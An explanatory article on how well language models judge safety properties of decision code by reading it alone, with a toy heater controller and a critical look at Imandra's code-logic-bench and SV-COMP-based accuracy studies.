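# Can language models find unsafe states and override rules by reading source code alone?

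## What a reader of decision code has to establish

Decision code is the part of a program that picks an action from its inputs. It determines whether a reactor controller shuts down, which of two orders ranks higher on a trading venue, or whether a routing system approves a path. Much of this code consists only of comparisons and if-statements, but it still goes wrong in a few recurring ways. A combination of inputs can produce an action that the designers had forbidden, an exception can cancel a rule that they thought absolute, or an input can fall in a gap between two conditions and lead to behavior that nobody chose.

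Engineers look for such faults by running the code on test inputs or by using software that analyzes it using logic. They can also paste the source code into a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether anything can go wrong. How much to trust the answer depends on what the model would have to work out to get it right, which a very small program can show.

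### A heater controller

The made-up controller below takes a whole-number temperature and two flags. An operator switches on `manual` to ask for heat, and `fault` comes on when the equipment detects a problem.

```
def decide(temp, manual, fault):
    mode = "HOLD"
    if temp < 60:
        mode = "HEAT"
    if 60 < temp < 80:
        mode = "IDLE"
    if temp > 80:
        mode = "OFF"
    if manual and not fault:
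        mode = "HEAT"
    return mode
```

A *state* is an assignment of values to the program's variables, and a *transition* is a step from one state to the next. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2025) treats an execution as a sequence of states. With temp at 81, manual on and fault off, the first two conditions fail, the third changes the mode from HOLD to OFF, and the last changes it from OFF to HEAT, so the controller returns HEAT.

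Suppose the designers had required that the controller never return HEAT above 80. That requirement is a *safety property*, which states that something bad never happens in any execution. The term comes from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), where the example is a message buffer of limited size and the bad event is a program adding a message when the buffer is full. Lamport distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens (for example, that the room reaches 60 degrees). Nearly all the faults considered here are violations of safety properties.

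A *reachable state* is a combination of variable values that some permitted input, or sequence of inputs, can produce. Temp 81 with manual on, fault off and mode HEAT is reachable, as the trace has just shown. No input produces temp 81 with manual off and mode HEAT when the call returns, so that combination is unreachable. The program can violate the property exactly when some forbidden state is reachable. This is easy to check for the heater because each call resets the mode. If the line that sets HOLD ran only once, at start-up, the mode would carry over between calls. With the override inactive, a heater at 60 would then stay in HEAT if it had warmed from 59 but in IDLE if it had cooled from 61, so a reader would have to consider earlier inputs as well as the current one.

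The last `if` is an *override rule*, a condition that replaces the result of the normal rules when it applies. It does nothing when the fault flag is on, so temp 81 gives OFF again. Its position also matters. If the same two lines came directly after the HOLD line, the temperature rules would overwrite their result at every temperature except 60 and 80, and the controller could never return HEAT above 80.

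A reader can also misjudge those two temperatures. The code compares strictly, so exactly 60 and exactly 80 match no temperature rule, which is easy to miss because "below 60, between 60 and 80, above 80" sounds complete in English. The two values form a *dead zone*, a narrow set of inputs that falls between the written conditions. When no explicit rule matches, the code uses its *fallback*, here HOLD, which stands unless the override applies.

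| temp | manual | fault | after the temperature rules | returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | on | off | OFF | HEAT |
| 81 | on | on | OFF | OFF |
| 60 | off | off | HOLD | HOLD |
| 80 | on | on | HOLD | HOLD |
| 80 | on | off | HOLD | HEAT |

Both patterns occur in code modelled on real systems. To test language models, Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 state machines, including a reactor safety system and the handshake that opens an encrypted web connection. In *Imandra CodeLogician*, they describe both patterns as characteristic of these machines.

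A reader cannot tell from the source code alone whether HOLD at 60 degrees is a fault, because the designers may have wanted the heater to wait there. The override at 81 counts as a violation only because somebody wrote down a property that forbids it. Dead zones often have no such property, so a reader has to notice the behaviour first and then ask whether anyone intended it.

### One input against all of them

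For the heater, the values 81, on and off are a *counterexample*, which means concrete inputs that make the program violate the property. Anyone can check them by tracing the code by hand in a minute, so it does not matter how a person or machine came up with them.

Changing the last condition to `manual and not fault and temp <= 80` repairs the program. No counterexample remains, but a reader can't establish this by trying a few inputs. The proof starts from the fact that only two lines assign HEAT. One requires a temperature below 60, the other requires a temperature of at most 80, and nothing changes the temperature during the call. So whenever the controller returns HEAT, the temperature is at most 80. This argument covers every integer, but it depends on there being only two lines that assign HEAT. In a file of a thousand lines, a reader could overlook a third assignment, and the argument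 would then seem just as convincing but would no longer prove the conclusion.

Programs that run for many steps need a stronger version of the same idea. In his 1977 paper, Lamport proved safety with an *invariant*, an assertion that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. His later book illustrates this with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 12 and 16, it gives 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4. The invariant is that the greatest common divisor doesn't change, and here it is 4 at every step. This is why the final answer is right for any pair of inputs, whereas listing the steps establishes the answer for only one pair.

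A *false alarm*, in which the reader reports a violation that cannot occur, is therefore easier to catch than a *missed violation*, in which the reader calls an unsafe program safe. Tracing the proposed inputs is enough to expose a false alarm. A missed violation comes with no inputs to trace, so a checker can examine only the reader's reasoning, if the reader gave any.

Larger systems show the same imbalance. A trading venue must rank orders consistently. If one order ranks above a second, and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. Lin and colleagues describe a real venue for which a formal tool found three specific orders that break this rule. Those three orders are enough to show that the ranking is inconsistent, whereas a proof of consistency would have had to cover every possible set of three.

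Some verdicts need more complex evidence than a list of inputs. A program that runs forever, for example, has no last step to point to. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, therefore required language models that predicted an endless run to supply a *witness*, which is evidence for a verdict in a form that a program can check. The witness was a graph of program states containing a cycle that an execution can repeat indefinitely.

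### Testing and the formal tools

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expects. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that it can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception that Dijkstra himself discussed, which is that running every input of a function with finitely many inputs is a proof. With a sensor that reports 0 to 200, the heater has 804 possible inputs, and a computer can quickly try them all. Random sampling is less reliable. A hundred random tests will almost certainly hit one of the 120 inputs that return HEAT at readings above 80, but only six inputs return HOLD, and the same number of tests has a 47% chance of missing all six. A tester who picks boundary values would find those six immediately if they also recognised HOLD as the wrong answer.

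The other three methods use *formal tools*, software that derives facts about all executions of a program by logic. Symbolic execution replaces the input values with symbols. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented it as a practical middle way between testing and proof. The tool keeps a *path condition*, a record of its assumptions about the inputs so far. If the path condition determines the outcome of an `if`, the tool follows that branch. Otherwise it follows both branches, adding the condition to one record and its negation to the other. In the heater, one path ends with "temp above 80, manual on, fault off" and the result HEAT, and a constraint solver can turn that into the concrete input 81. On another path all three temperature conditions fail, which leaves exactly 60 and 80, so the tool finds the dead zone without anyone looking for it. Every completed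 path corresponds to at least one real input, and no two path conditions overlap. The method's weak point is loops, which can make the tree of paths infinite, and for this reason King still classed it as a kind of testing. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe its purpose as testing whether a piece of software can violate certain properties, which closely fits decision code.

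Model checking treats the program as a finite graph of states joined by transitions and searches it exhaustively for a forbidden state. If the search finds one, most tools print the sequence of steps that leads there. In *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), who won the award for inventing the method, call these traces invaluable for debugging and add that some people use model checking only for this purpose. The obstacle is the number of states. A counter of n bits has 2ⁿ of them, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ in combination. The heater, with a 32-bit temperature and four settings of the flags, has about 17 billion inputs, and a second 32-bit sensor would raise that to more than 10¹⁹. Abstraction greatly reduces the number of cases here because the code only compares the temperature with 60 and 80. Five temperature classes and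 the four flag settings make 20 cases, and checking those covers every input. Where no such abstraction is available, engineers often check a small instance of the system, with few processes or few messages in transit. Lamport notes that deciding whether that is enough takes engineering judgement.

Region decomposition, the method behind the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, divides all possible inputs into finitely many *regions*. Each region is a set of inputs, described by constraints, on which the program behaves in one way, and the tool, ImandraX, supplies sample inputs for each. Their introductory example is a discount rule with two kinds of customer and a threshold at an order size of 100, which gives four regions. The heater has eight, one for each pairing of a temperature case with an outcome of the override. The regions together cover every input, so the list is complete, and nobody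 has to state a property in advance to obtain it. The method is therefore well suited to finding dead zones. However, a language model must first translate the Python source into ImandraX's own modelling language, and the results apply to the original only as far as the translation is faithful.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No method can answer such questions correctly for all programs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). In modern terms, the theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

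"Can return HEAT above 80" is such a property, and a variant of the heater shows why it is difficult to check. Suppose a controller first runs some program P to the end and then returns HEAT, whatever the temperature. It returns HEAT at 81 if P eventually stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. A perfect checker for the heater property would therefore let us determine whether any given P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

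The proof relies on programs that may run without limit. The original heater has no loops, and a finite range of temperatures can be checked completely. Even if temp could be any integer, comparisons with 60 and 80 would divide the number line into five pieces, and one check per piece would be enough. More generally, any program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search eventually ends, though it can take far too long to be useful. Undecidability returns with loops over data of unlimited size, and sometimes with arithmetic alone. King observed that once a program multiplies integers of arbitrary size, no mechanical procedure can resolve every `if`.

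A language model together with its procedure for choosing words is an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to it, as it does to every formal tool, and no model will be right about all programs. But the theorem does not limit a model's accuracy on a given collection of programs, and it gives no reason to expect a model to do worse than a model checker. Because of undecidability, formal tools sometimes return no answer, and Sultan and colleagues let their language models answer "unknown" for the same reason. Undecidability does not explain a model's errors about a controller with finitely many states.

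### Grades of source-only reading

*Source-only reading* means judging what a program can do from its text, without running it or calling a formal tool. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses the term "execution-free code judgment" for much the same activity. Researchers have tested it under quite different conditions, and a score from one set of conditions does not carry over to another.

In the most restrictive condition, the model gets the code in a single prompt and must give its verdict without writing anything first, so it has to trace even the short path from HOLD to OFF to HEAT inside the network. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports baseline results of this kind for 14 models, averaged over four runs each, and separately examines what changes when the models may think first. Its programs come from SV-COMP, the yearly International Competition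 on Software Verification, and each has a known verdict.

With extended reasoning, the model still receives only the text, but it can work through many intermediate steps before it answers, such as tracing paths, trying candidate inputs and rechecking a conclusion. Sultan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models this way, with the older GPT-4o as a baseline without reasoning. They also drew 20 answers per program, and in one scoring accepted a verdict only if ten sampled answers did not contradict each other. Those figures come from combining several answers, which takes more compute than generating one.

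An agent can go further by opening files, searching for definitions and following calls through a whole repository without executing the repository's code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), agents had up to 100 steps with command-line tools. They could not run the project or its tests, or look at the commit history. They could run small separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves, which slightly stretches the definition of source-only reading, although they never ran the code they were judging.

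One of their cases shows what browsing can add. A model judged two proposed fixes to Django, a widely used web framework, to be equivalent because it assumed `format()` was Python's built-in function. Elsewhere in the same file, Django defines its own `format()`, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number, so one of the fixes fails. The model could not have learned this from the changed lines alone. On average, though, the gain from browsing was modest. In March 2026 Ugare and Chandra reported how well models predicted whether each of 200 AI-written patches would fare the same in the project's tests as a known correct patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80.0% of the time from a single prompt and 84.5% when it could browse. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 86.0% to 87.0%, and reached 87.5% when the prompt simply included the full text of the files that the patches changed.

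## A benchmark built for decision code, and how far to trust its scores

Contest programs and patches to a web framework have little in common with decision code such as a reactor controller. The closest benchmark is code-logic-bench, a set of 50 Python state machines that Imandra released in January 2026. The company makes ImandraX, the formal tool that carries out region decomposition, and also sells CodeLogician, an agent in which a language model translates code for ImandraX and then puts the results into words.

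The benchmark compares language models that read only the source code with language models that use CodeLogician. Only the first group directly tests source-only reading. But the answers Imandra treats as correct also came from CodeLogician, so the first group's scores are only as reliable as CodeLogician's analysis.

### Fifty machines with three questions each

Lin and colleagues modelled the machines on systems in production use. Besides the reactor and the encrypted connection, the machines include a warehouse controller that assigns orders to robots, a market maker that hedges its options, and a group of internet routers that exchange paths. Each machine has explicit states, a step function that computes the next state, and a counter or timestamp that tracks time. Besides their override rules and dead zones, many also have safety or risk limits that they must never exceed.

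Lin and colleagues work in detail through one machine that plans freight transport. It approves or rejects a route based on the means of transport, the cargo, the weather and the political situation, and it can switch on emergency routing. The first question is how many distinct scenarios exist for sea transport amid tensions, sanctions or war, and the answer in the key is 117. The second is whether the machine can ever reject standard cargo that travels by air. It can, during a hurricane, if the region is a war zone or under sanctions.

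The third question is whether approved air routes for cargo worth more than 100,000 with a deadline under 24 hours always activate emergency routing. They do. Emergency routing requires three of four conditions, and two are given in the question. A third is a journey of less than 72 hours, which every flight meets because the base time is 8 hours and bad weather can at most triple it.

According to the benchmark's public repository, Imandra's *code-logic-bench*, the models without CodeLogician received only the source code and the questions. They could evidently write out their reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.5 changed its verdict on the third transport question partway through its answer.

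### How Imandra produced the answer key

The first step is to translate the Python code into IML, Imandra's modelling language. IML is a restricted form of the programming language OCaml in which a function cannot change anything outside itself, so all its effects appear in its output. Imandra's documentation, *CodeLogician Agent*, describes the procedure. The agent records the types of the variables and any outside libraries, rewrites loops as recursive functions, and turns global variables into values that one function passes to the next. A language model then writes the IML version, and ImandraX accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent tries again using the error message, and after three failures it normally asks a person.

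Some code, such as a call to an outside library, has no direct translation. The agent can replace it with an *opaque function*, which has a known type but unknown behaviour. Users can add assumptions about that behaviour, but any conclusion that relies on those assumptions holds only if they are true.

ImandraX analyses the IML version in two ways. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the property as a true-or-false function and tries to prove that the function returns true for every input. If the property fails, it looks for a counterexample. It can follow recursive functions for a limited number of steps, which suits the search for counterexamples, or use induction to cover executions of any length. For questions about scenarios, it uses region decomposition. A user can restrict the analysis with a *side condition*, such as sea transport only, and can name *basis functions*, whose internal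 branches the tool ignores.

Finally, a language model writes the answers from these results. Logic guarantees only the analysis, so a mistake in the translation before it or the write-up after it could still put a wrong answer in the key.

### Seven metrics and five models

Four language models graded the answers against the key on seven metrics, each with a maximum of 1.

| Metric | What it measures |
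|---|---|
| State space estimation accuracy | How close the model's count of scenarios comes to the number of regions in the key |
| Outcome precision | Whether the answer gives exact conditions (1.0), roughly correct values (0.5) or only a correct description in words (0.2) |
| Direction accuracy | Whether the conclusion is correct, especially on yes-or-no questions, with part of the credit depending on the reasoning |
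| Coverage completeness | What share of the scenarios in the key the answer identifies |
| Control flow understanding | Whether the answer gets branches, overrides and the order of conditions right |
| Edge case detection | How well the answer identifies unusual or counterintuitive cases |
| Decision boundary clarity | Whether the answer states exactly where the behaviour changes |

Lin and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Grok Code Fast 1 from xAI. Their overall mean scores ranged from about 0.53 to 0.60, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.601 and GPT-5.2 at 0.589. Scores varied far more by metric than by model, from a mean of 0.186 for counting scenarios to 0.746 for control flow.

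### A perfect score by definition

Lin and colleagues give CodeLogician a score of 1.0 on every metric. This is not a measured result. CodeLogician's answers are the key, so they were bound to match it. The reported gap of 40 to 47 percentage points is simply the distance from each model's score to 1.0. (The abstract has 41 to 47, which does not quite fit the 0.601 of Claude Opus 4.5.)

The models' scores are still informative if the answer key is right, but they don't measure how often CodeLogician makes mistakes. To measure that, Lin and colleagues would have needed correct answers from another source, such as a second formal tool with its own translation or, for machines with few enough inputs, running the Python code on every possible input.

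The comparison also lacks any condition between reading alone and full formal analysis, so it can't show how much of the gap would close with a simpler aid, such as letting the model run the code on a few inputs. Lin and colleagues call the models' limitations "fundamental to current LLM architectures". The experiment can't establish that, because it scored five models against an answer key without varying the architecture or testing for an upper limit on performance.

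### Does the formal version match the Python?

ImandraX analyses the IML translation, not the original Python. Before accepting a translation, it checks that the types fit together and that no definition is missing, but a translation with one wrong comparison can pass both checks. If a translation of the heater controller changed `60 < temp` to `60 <= temp`, ImandraX would correctly analyse a controller with no gap at 60 degrees. A language model that noticed the HOLD at 60 in the Python would then lose points for a correct answer.

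Imandra's *Introduction* to CodeLogician addresses this problem under the heading "How do you know the model is right?" Imandra judges this by functional equivalence, meaning that both versions give the same outputs for the same inputs, and uses region decomposition to choose the inputs. Its software can turn each region's sample inputs and expected result into Python tests. These tests would catch many mistakes, but the regions come from the IML version, which in the faulty heater puts 60 in the IDLE region. The test would expose the error only if the tool happened to pick 60 as the sample for that region.

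Readers can try a similar comparison on two case studies in the paper by Lin and colleagues, because its appendices include the Python. One concerns orders on the London Stock Exchange that expire at a set time. If that time falls during an auction, the order must survive until the auction has finished, so it must never expire at the same time as the auction ends. ImandraX found a case where it does. An auction and an order are both due to end at time 2700, and a separate rule extends the auction by one tick. The rule that protects the order moves its expiry to 2701, the auction's new end time. Tracing the Python by hand leads to the same forbidden state, so the counterexample is valid for the original program.

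The other case study is harder to reconcile with its code. The program takes a list of payments and computes one net amount for each party, which should never increase the parties' exposure. ImandraX's counterexample is a payment of −10,834 in which the payer and the receiver are both the empty string. The Python in the appendix would raise an error for this payment, because it allows neither negative amounts nor payments from a party to itself. Lin and colleagues also calculate a net exposure of 21,668 by counting the payer and the receiver separately. The function in the appendix would store both amounts under the same name, so they would cancel to zero.

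In another mismatch, Lin and colleagues report that ImandraX proved this property after they repaired the program, but the Python check for it fails even on an ordinary payment of 100 from A to B, because the net amounts of −100 and +100 add up to 200 in absolute terms. ImandraX must therefore have proved something other than the check in the appendix. The appendix may contain a different version of the program. The mismatch does not show that any of the 50 benchmark machines has a faulty key, but only a line-by-line comparison reveals this kind of discrepancy.

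Anyone can check the counterexamples in the key by running them in the original Python. The same check works when a language model disagrees with the key. For one data-protection machine, a model concluded that the program could violate a privacy property that ImandraX had proved. If the model gave concrete inputs, running them would show whether it had raised a false alarm or found an error in the translation. A proof or a region count is harder to check because someone has to establish that the Python and its translation agree on every input.

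### What counts as a scenario

Even when the translation is perfect, the answer key can be disputable, because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. A typical question in Imandra's repository is "How many distinct output scenarios exist?" For the heater, one could answer four, the number of different modes it can return. Region decomposition gives eight. Someone who also distinguishes "manual off" from "manual on with a fault" would get twelve. Basis functions can also change the number, since the tool does not count branches inside them.

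Only one of these numbers gets full credit. Coverage completeness has the same problem because it also compares answers with the scenarios in the key. These two metrics have the lowest means, 0.186 and 0.490. The average over all seven metrics is about 0.57, and without these two it would be about 0.66. Some of the lost points reflect scenarios that the models overlooked, but the averages do not separate those from disagreements about what to count.

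Lin and colleagues made the scoring somewhat lenient. When several ways of scoring coverage fit an answer, the graders had to use the one most favourable to the model, and an answer that merely acknowledged several scenarios earned 0.25.

### Partial credit and model graders

The scoring rules for exact conditions can penalise a correct answer. An answer with the right value but an "approximately equivalent" comparison earns 0.8. Lin and colleagues give the example of "≥ 20" against "> 19", which mean the same thing for whole numbers. ImandraX rewrites comparisons in this way. In the discount example, the code tests whether an order is larger than 100, and the tool reports the condition as "at least 101". In the regions for the transport machine, the code's "more than 100,000" likewise becomes "at least 100,001". A language model that copied the condition straight from the source could therefore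 lose a fifth of the credit if the grader applied the rule literally.

Grading the reasoning is harder still. Direction accuracy is 1.0 for a correct conclusion with sound reasoning and 0.75 for a correct conclusion with flawed or incomplete reasoning. The key gives the correct conclusion, but a model may reach it by an argument that isn't in the key. The grader must then judge that argument by reading code, which is the ability being tested. Using four graders makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but it doesn't help with errors that all four share.

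Lin and colleagues plan to add deterministic checks, which give the same result every time and do not rely on a language model's judgement. Several parts of the grading would suit such checks. A program can compare two numbers or two yes-or-no verdicts, and a constraint solver can determine whether "more than 100" and "at least 101" describe the same whole numbers. It would still be hard to check automatically whether an explanation is sound.

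Partial credit also makes it hard to tell how many verdicts were correct. A wrong conclusion can earn 0.25 if the answer identifies some relevant factors. A model with a mean of 0.6 on direction accuracy could have been right 80% of the time, if every correct verdict came with flawed reasoning and every wrong one earned nothing. It could also have been right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, if every correct verdict was fully sound and every wrong one earned 0.25. The grade of 0.5 for partly correct answers widens this range further.

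The overall score measures the correctness of verdicts even less directly, because direction accuracy is only one of its seven parts. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.601 does not mean that it judged 60% of the safety properties correctly. The score also does not distinguish missed violations from false alarms, although a missed violation is usually much worse for a reactor controller.

### Imandra's interest and the later scores

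The paper's eight authors all work at Imandra, which sells CodeLogician for $25 to $799 a month. Imandra's marketing page *AI reasoning where correctness matters most* cites the gap of 41 to 47 points and calls formal reasoning "a prerequisite for scalable and trustworthy AI-generated software". The company chose the machines, the questions and the metrics, and gave the metrics equal weight in the average. Its tool is designed to count regions, for example, but few engineers would need the exact number. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but a group with nothing to sell might have given more weight to finding violations.

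By May 2026 Imandra had added a newer model to the results on its product page, *Logical reasoning for AI coding agents*. Among models without the tool, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 64.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (61.7%), GPT-5.2 (61.3%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.4%), Grok Code Fast 1 (56.1%) and Gemini 3 Pro (55.0%).

At least three of these figures differ from the paper's. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.6 points, GPT-5.2 gained 2.4, and the lowest score rose from about 53% to 55.0%. Imandra does not explain the changes, but it may have collected new answers, regraded the old ones or corrected the answer key. GPT-5.2's gain is twice the 1.2-point lead that Claude Opus 4.5 had over it in the paper, so the benchmark gives little reason to rank one above the other. The 3.2-point improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is only somewhat larger than these unexplained changes.

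As of December 2026, there appear to be no published scores for later models and no replication by anyone outside Imandra. Imandra's public repository contains the material for a replication, including the Python source, the IML version, the questions, both sets of answers, the scores and the tool's raw output for each machine. Rerunning Imandra's scripts would test whether the grading is stable, but it would compare the answers with the same key. It would be more informative to run the sample inputs for each region, and any counterexamples the language models proposed, through the original Python, because that would test the key directly. This would not require ImandraX.

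## Detecting reachable unsafe states: accuracy on programs with known answers

Imandra's scores do not measure how often a model labels an unsafe program safe. To measure this, researchers need programs with known verdicts and must count missed violations separately from false alarms. SV-COMP offers about 40,000 such tasks written in C.

In the competition, a call to a function named `reach_error` marks an unsafe state, and the property holds if no execution ever calls it. For the heater, a tester would add the line `if temp > 80 and mode == "HEAT": reach_error()` just before the return and let the three inputs take any value. The heater can reach the forbidden state if and only if some execution makes that call.

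### Five hundred C programs

For *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (May 2026), Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues built a benchmark from 500 of these tasks, 100 for each of five properties. Reachability means that the program never calls the error function, and termination means that it always ends. Memory safety means that it never accesses memory invalidly, frees it invalidly or leaks it. The last two properties are the absence of overflow, where signed integers grow beyond their range, and the absence of data races, where threads access the same memory in conflicting ways.

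Half of the tasks in each group violate their property. Without this balance, a model could have scored about 80% by never reporting a problem, because about 80% of the original tasks satisfy their property. Each program is a single file of at most 400 lines, with a median of 56. Bayer and colleagues deleted all comments, which formal tools ignore but which might have revealed the answer to a language model.

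Every model received the program, a definition of the single property to check and an explanation of SV-COMP's special functions, such as those that return an arbitrary value. It had to end its answer with OKAY or ERROR. The models' separate reasoning mode was off in the baseline, but the prompt asked them to go through the code step by step, and the published answers contain several sentences of reasoning before the verdict.

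The table gives the share of correct verdicts for eight of the 14 models, averaged over four runs.

| Model | All properties, property holds | All properties, property violated | Reachability, property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 84.2% | 67.5% |
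| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 93.8% | 41.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5% | 38.7% | 46.0% |

Nearly every model does well on the half of the test where programs satisfy their property, but a model that always answered OKAY would score 100% there without finding any violations. Scores vary much more on the half where programs violate their property, and four of the 14 models found fewer than half of the violations. Larger models did not always find more. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, found 50.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with about a thirtieth as many, found 84.1%.

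Judging by the scores on this balanced set, Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 92% of the time when it answered OKAY, and Mistral Large 3 was right about 66% of the time. Both figures would be higher on a set where violations are rarer.

Reachability is the property closest to the faults in decision code. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised every program in which the error call was unreachable and missed five or six of the 50 in which it was reachable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about a third of the reachable cases. Each group has only 50 programs, so one program changes a score by two percentage points. The gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between the two Claude models is too large to dismiss. Most models found fewer violations in longer programs.

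The baseline probably understates what some of these models could do. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found 77.8% of the violations instead of 56.9%, and it still recognised 95% of the programs without one. But the smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing, and DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, did no better than DeepSeek V3.2. The baseline could also overstate the models' ability if they had seen these public programs in training. Bayer and colleagues did not test for this, though they think it unlikely that the verdicts appeared alongside the programs.

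### How models miss a violation

In one run of all 14 models, Bayer and colleagues counted 1,069 missed violations and 148 false alarms. They read some of the wrong answers themselves and had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a cause to each one.

| Cause of the missed violation | All five properties | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the case that triggers it | 44% | 37% |
| Saw the fault but dismissed it | 27% | 21% |
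| Reasoned incorrectly | 19% | 33% |
| Confused "can" with "must" | 8% | 5% |
| Barely analysed the code | 1% | 5% |

These shares mainly describe weak models. Going by the average scores, the six models that found the fewest violations account for roughly three quarters of the 1,069 misses, and Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for about 20 of them. The classification also depends on the judgement of a model that took the test.

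In the most common kind of miss, the model traces only the ordinary path through the program and overlooks the input that breaks it. One program searches an array of 1,024 numbers for a zero, and its loop reads the next element before checking that the index is in range. If the array contains no zero, the loop reads one element past the end. Qwen3-8B labeled this program safe in all eight attempts, four of them with reasoning on. Its justification was that the array was a normal local variable, and it did not work out which index values could occur. Testing the heater only at 55, 70 and 90 degrees with manual off would miss its override in much the same way.

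In some wrong answers, the model finds the fault but dismisses it. One program declares a record of eight 4-byte integers and one 8-byte number, 40 bytes in all. It then calls `memset`, a standard function that fills memory with a given value, to write 41 zero bytes starting at the record's address, so the last byte falls outside the record. Devstral 2 123B, a coding model from Mistral, identified the extra byte but argued that it would still land on the stack, the area of memory that holds local variables, and so would not crash the program. It called this acceptable and answered OKAY.

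The program is unsafe under SV-COMP's property, which requires every access to stay within the object it refers to, although the extra byte may well do no harm in practice. The prompt may have contributed slightly to the mistake, since it included an instruction to answer OKAY even if the code had other kinds of problems. A model would make the same error with decision code if it noticed that manual mode can heat at 81 degrees but approved the controller because no sensible operator would do that.

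A person can recover many of these cases by reading the explanation as well as the verdict, because the explanation describes the fault. A verdict can also leave out information about a fault that the model has already computed. *Reva* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing the code, instead of its verdict. On a standard collection of vulnerable and harmless functions, the detector matched or beat agents that ran on the same model, and it raised fewer false alarms.

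Wrong reasoning often sounds convincing. For example, half of the models got the wrong answer on a short program with two numbers, i and j, and a loop that runs while both are positive. If i is smaller, the loop swaps them. If i is larger, it sets j equal to i. If they are equal, it subtracts 1 from i. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation was that i keeps shrinking and must eventually reach zero. But starting from 4 and 5, the values go to 5 and 4, then 5 and 5, then 4 and 5 again, so the loop never ends. Although the subtraction does happen regularly, the swap undoes it each time. Errors of this kind account for a third of the missed reachability violations, a much larger share than for the other properties combined.

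Models confuse "can" with "must" mostly in questions about termination. One program loops until a function that returns arbitrary values returns true. Mistral Large 3 concluded that the program terminates because the function can return true at any point. But the function can also return false forever, and termination must hold for every execution. The same mistake with the heater would be to call it safe because it can return OFF at 81 degrees.

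### Language models against verification tools

Bayer and colleagues compared language models only with each other, but Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, also compared them with formal tools. Their system, NLForge, has a language model check a C program one function at a time, starting with the functions that call no others, and pass on a plain-English summary of each. The verdict does not rely on any formal tool. Li and Song ran NLForge with four models on 2,786 tasks from SV-COMP 2026 about memory errors, leaks and integer overflow.

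The comparison uses the official competition results of the three best tools in the memory-safety category. CPAchecker combines several kinds of analysis. Symbiotic removes irrelevant code and then applies symbolic execution. UAutomizer looks for paths to an error, tries to prove them impossible and generalises each proof to cover more paths. All three can return "unknown", which the language models never did.

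| System | Violations found | Missed violations | Safe programs confirmed | False alarms | Undecided | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 1,166 | 354 | 0 | −2,198 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 1,290 | 230 | 0 | −5,279 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 1,190 | 330 | 0 | −4,439 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 1,096 | 424 | 0 | −6,824 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 1,365 | 0 | 247 | 3,904 |
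| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 1,263 | 0 | 301 | 3,682 |
| UAutomizer | 620 | 0 | 1,271 | 0 | 895 | 3,162 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more violations than any of the formal tools and missed only four. It also raised 354 false alarms, on 23% of the programs that satisfied their property. CPAchecker made no errors but left 247 programs undecided, nearly all of which involved data structures such as linked lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on the same programs and raised a false alarm on 44% of the safe ones. The comparison somewhat favours the formal tools because the competition's programs are public and developers can prepare their tools for them.

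The last column gives each tool's score under SV-COMP's point system. A tool gets 1 point for reporting a real violation and 2 for confirming a safe program. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a missed violation, and an answer of "unknown" scores 0. The totals are not adjusted for category size, as they are in the competition. The maximum possible score is 4,306. All four language models scored below 0, the score a tool would get by answering "unknown" every time.

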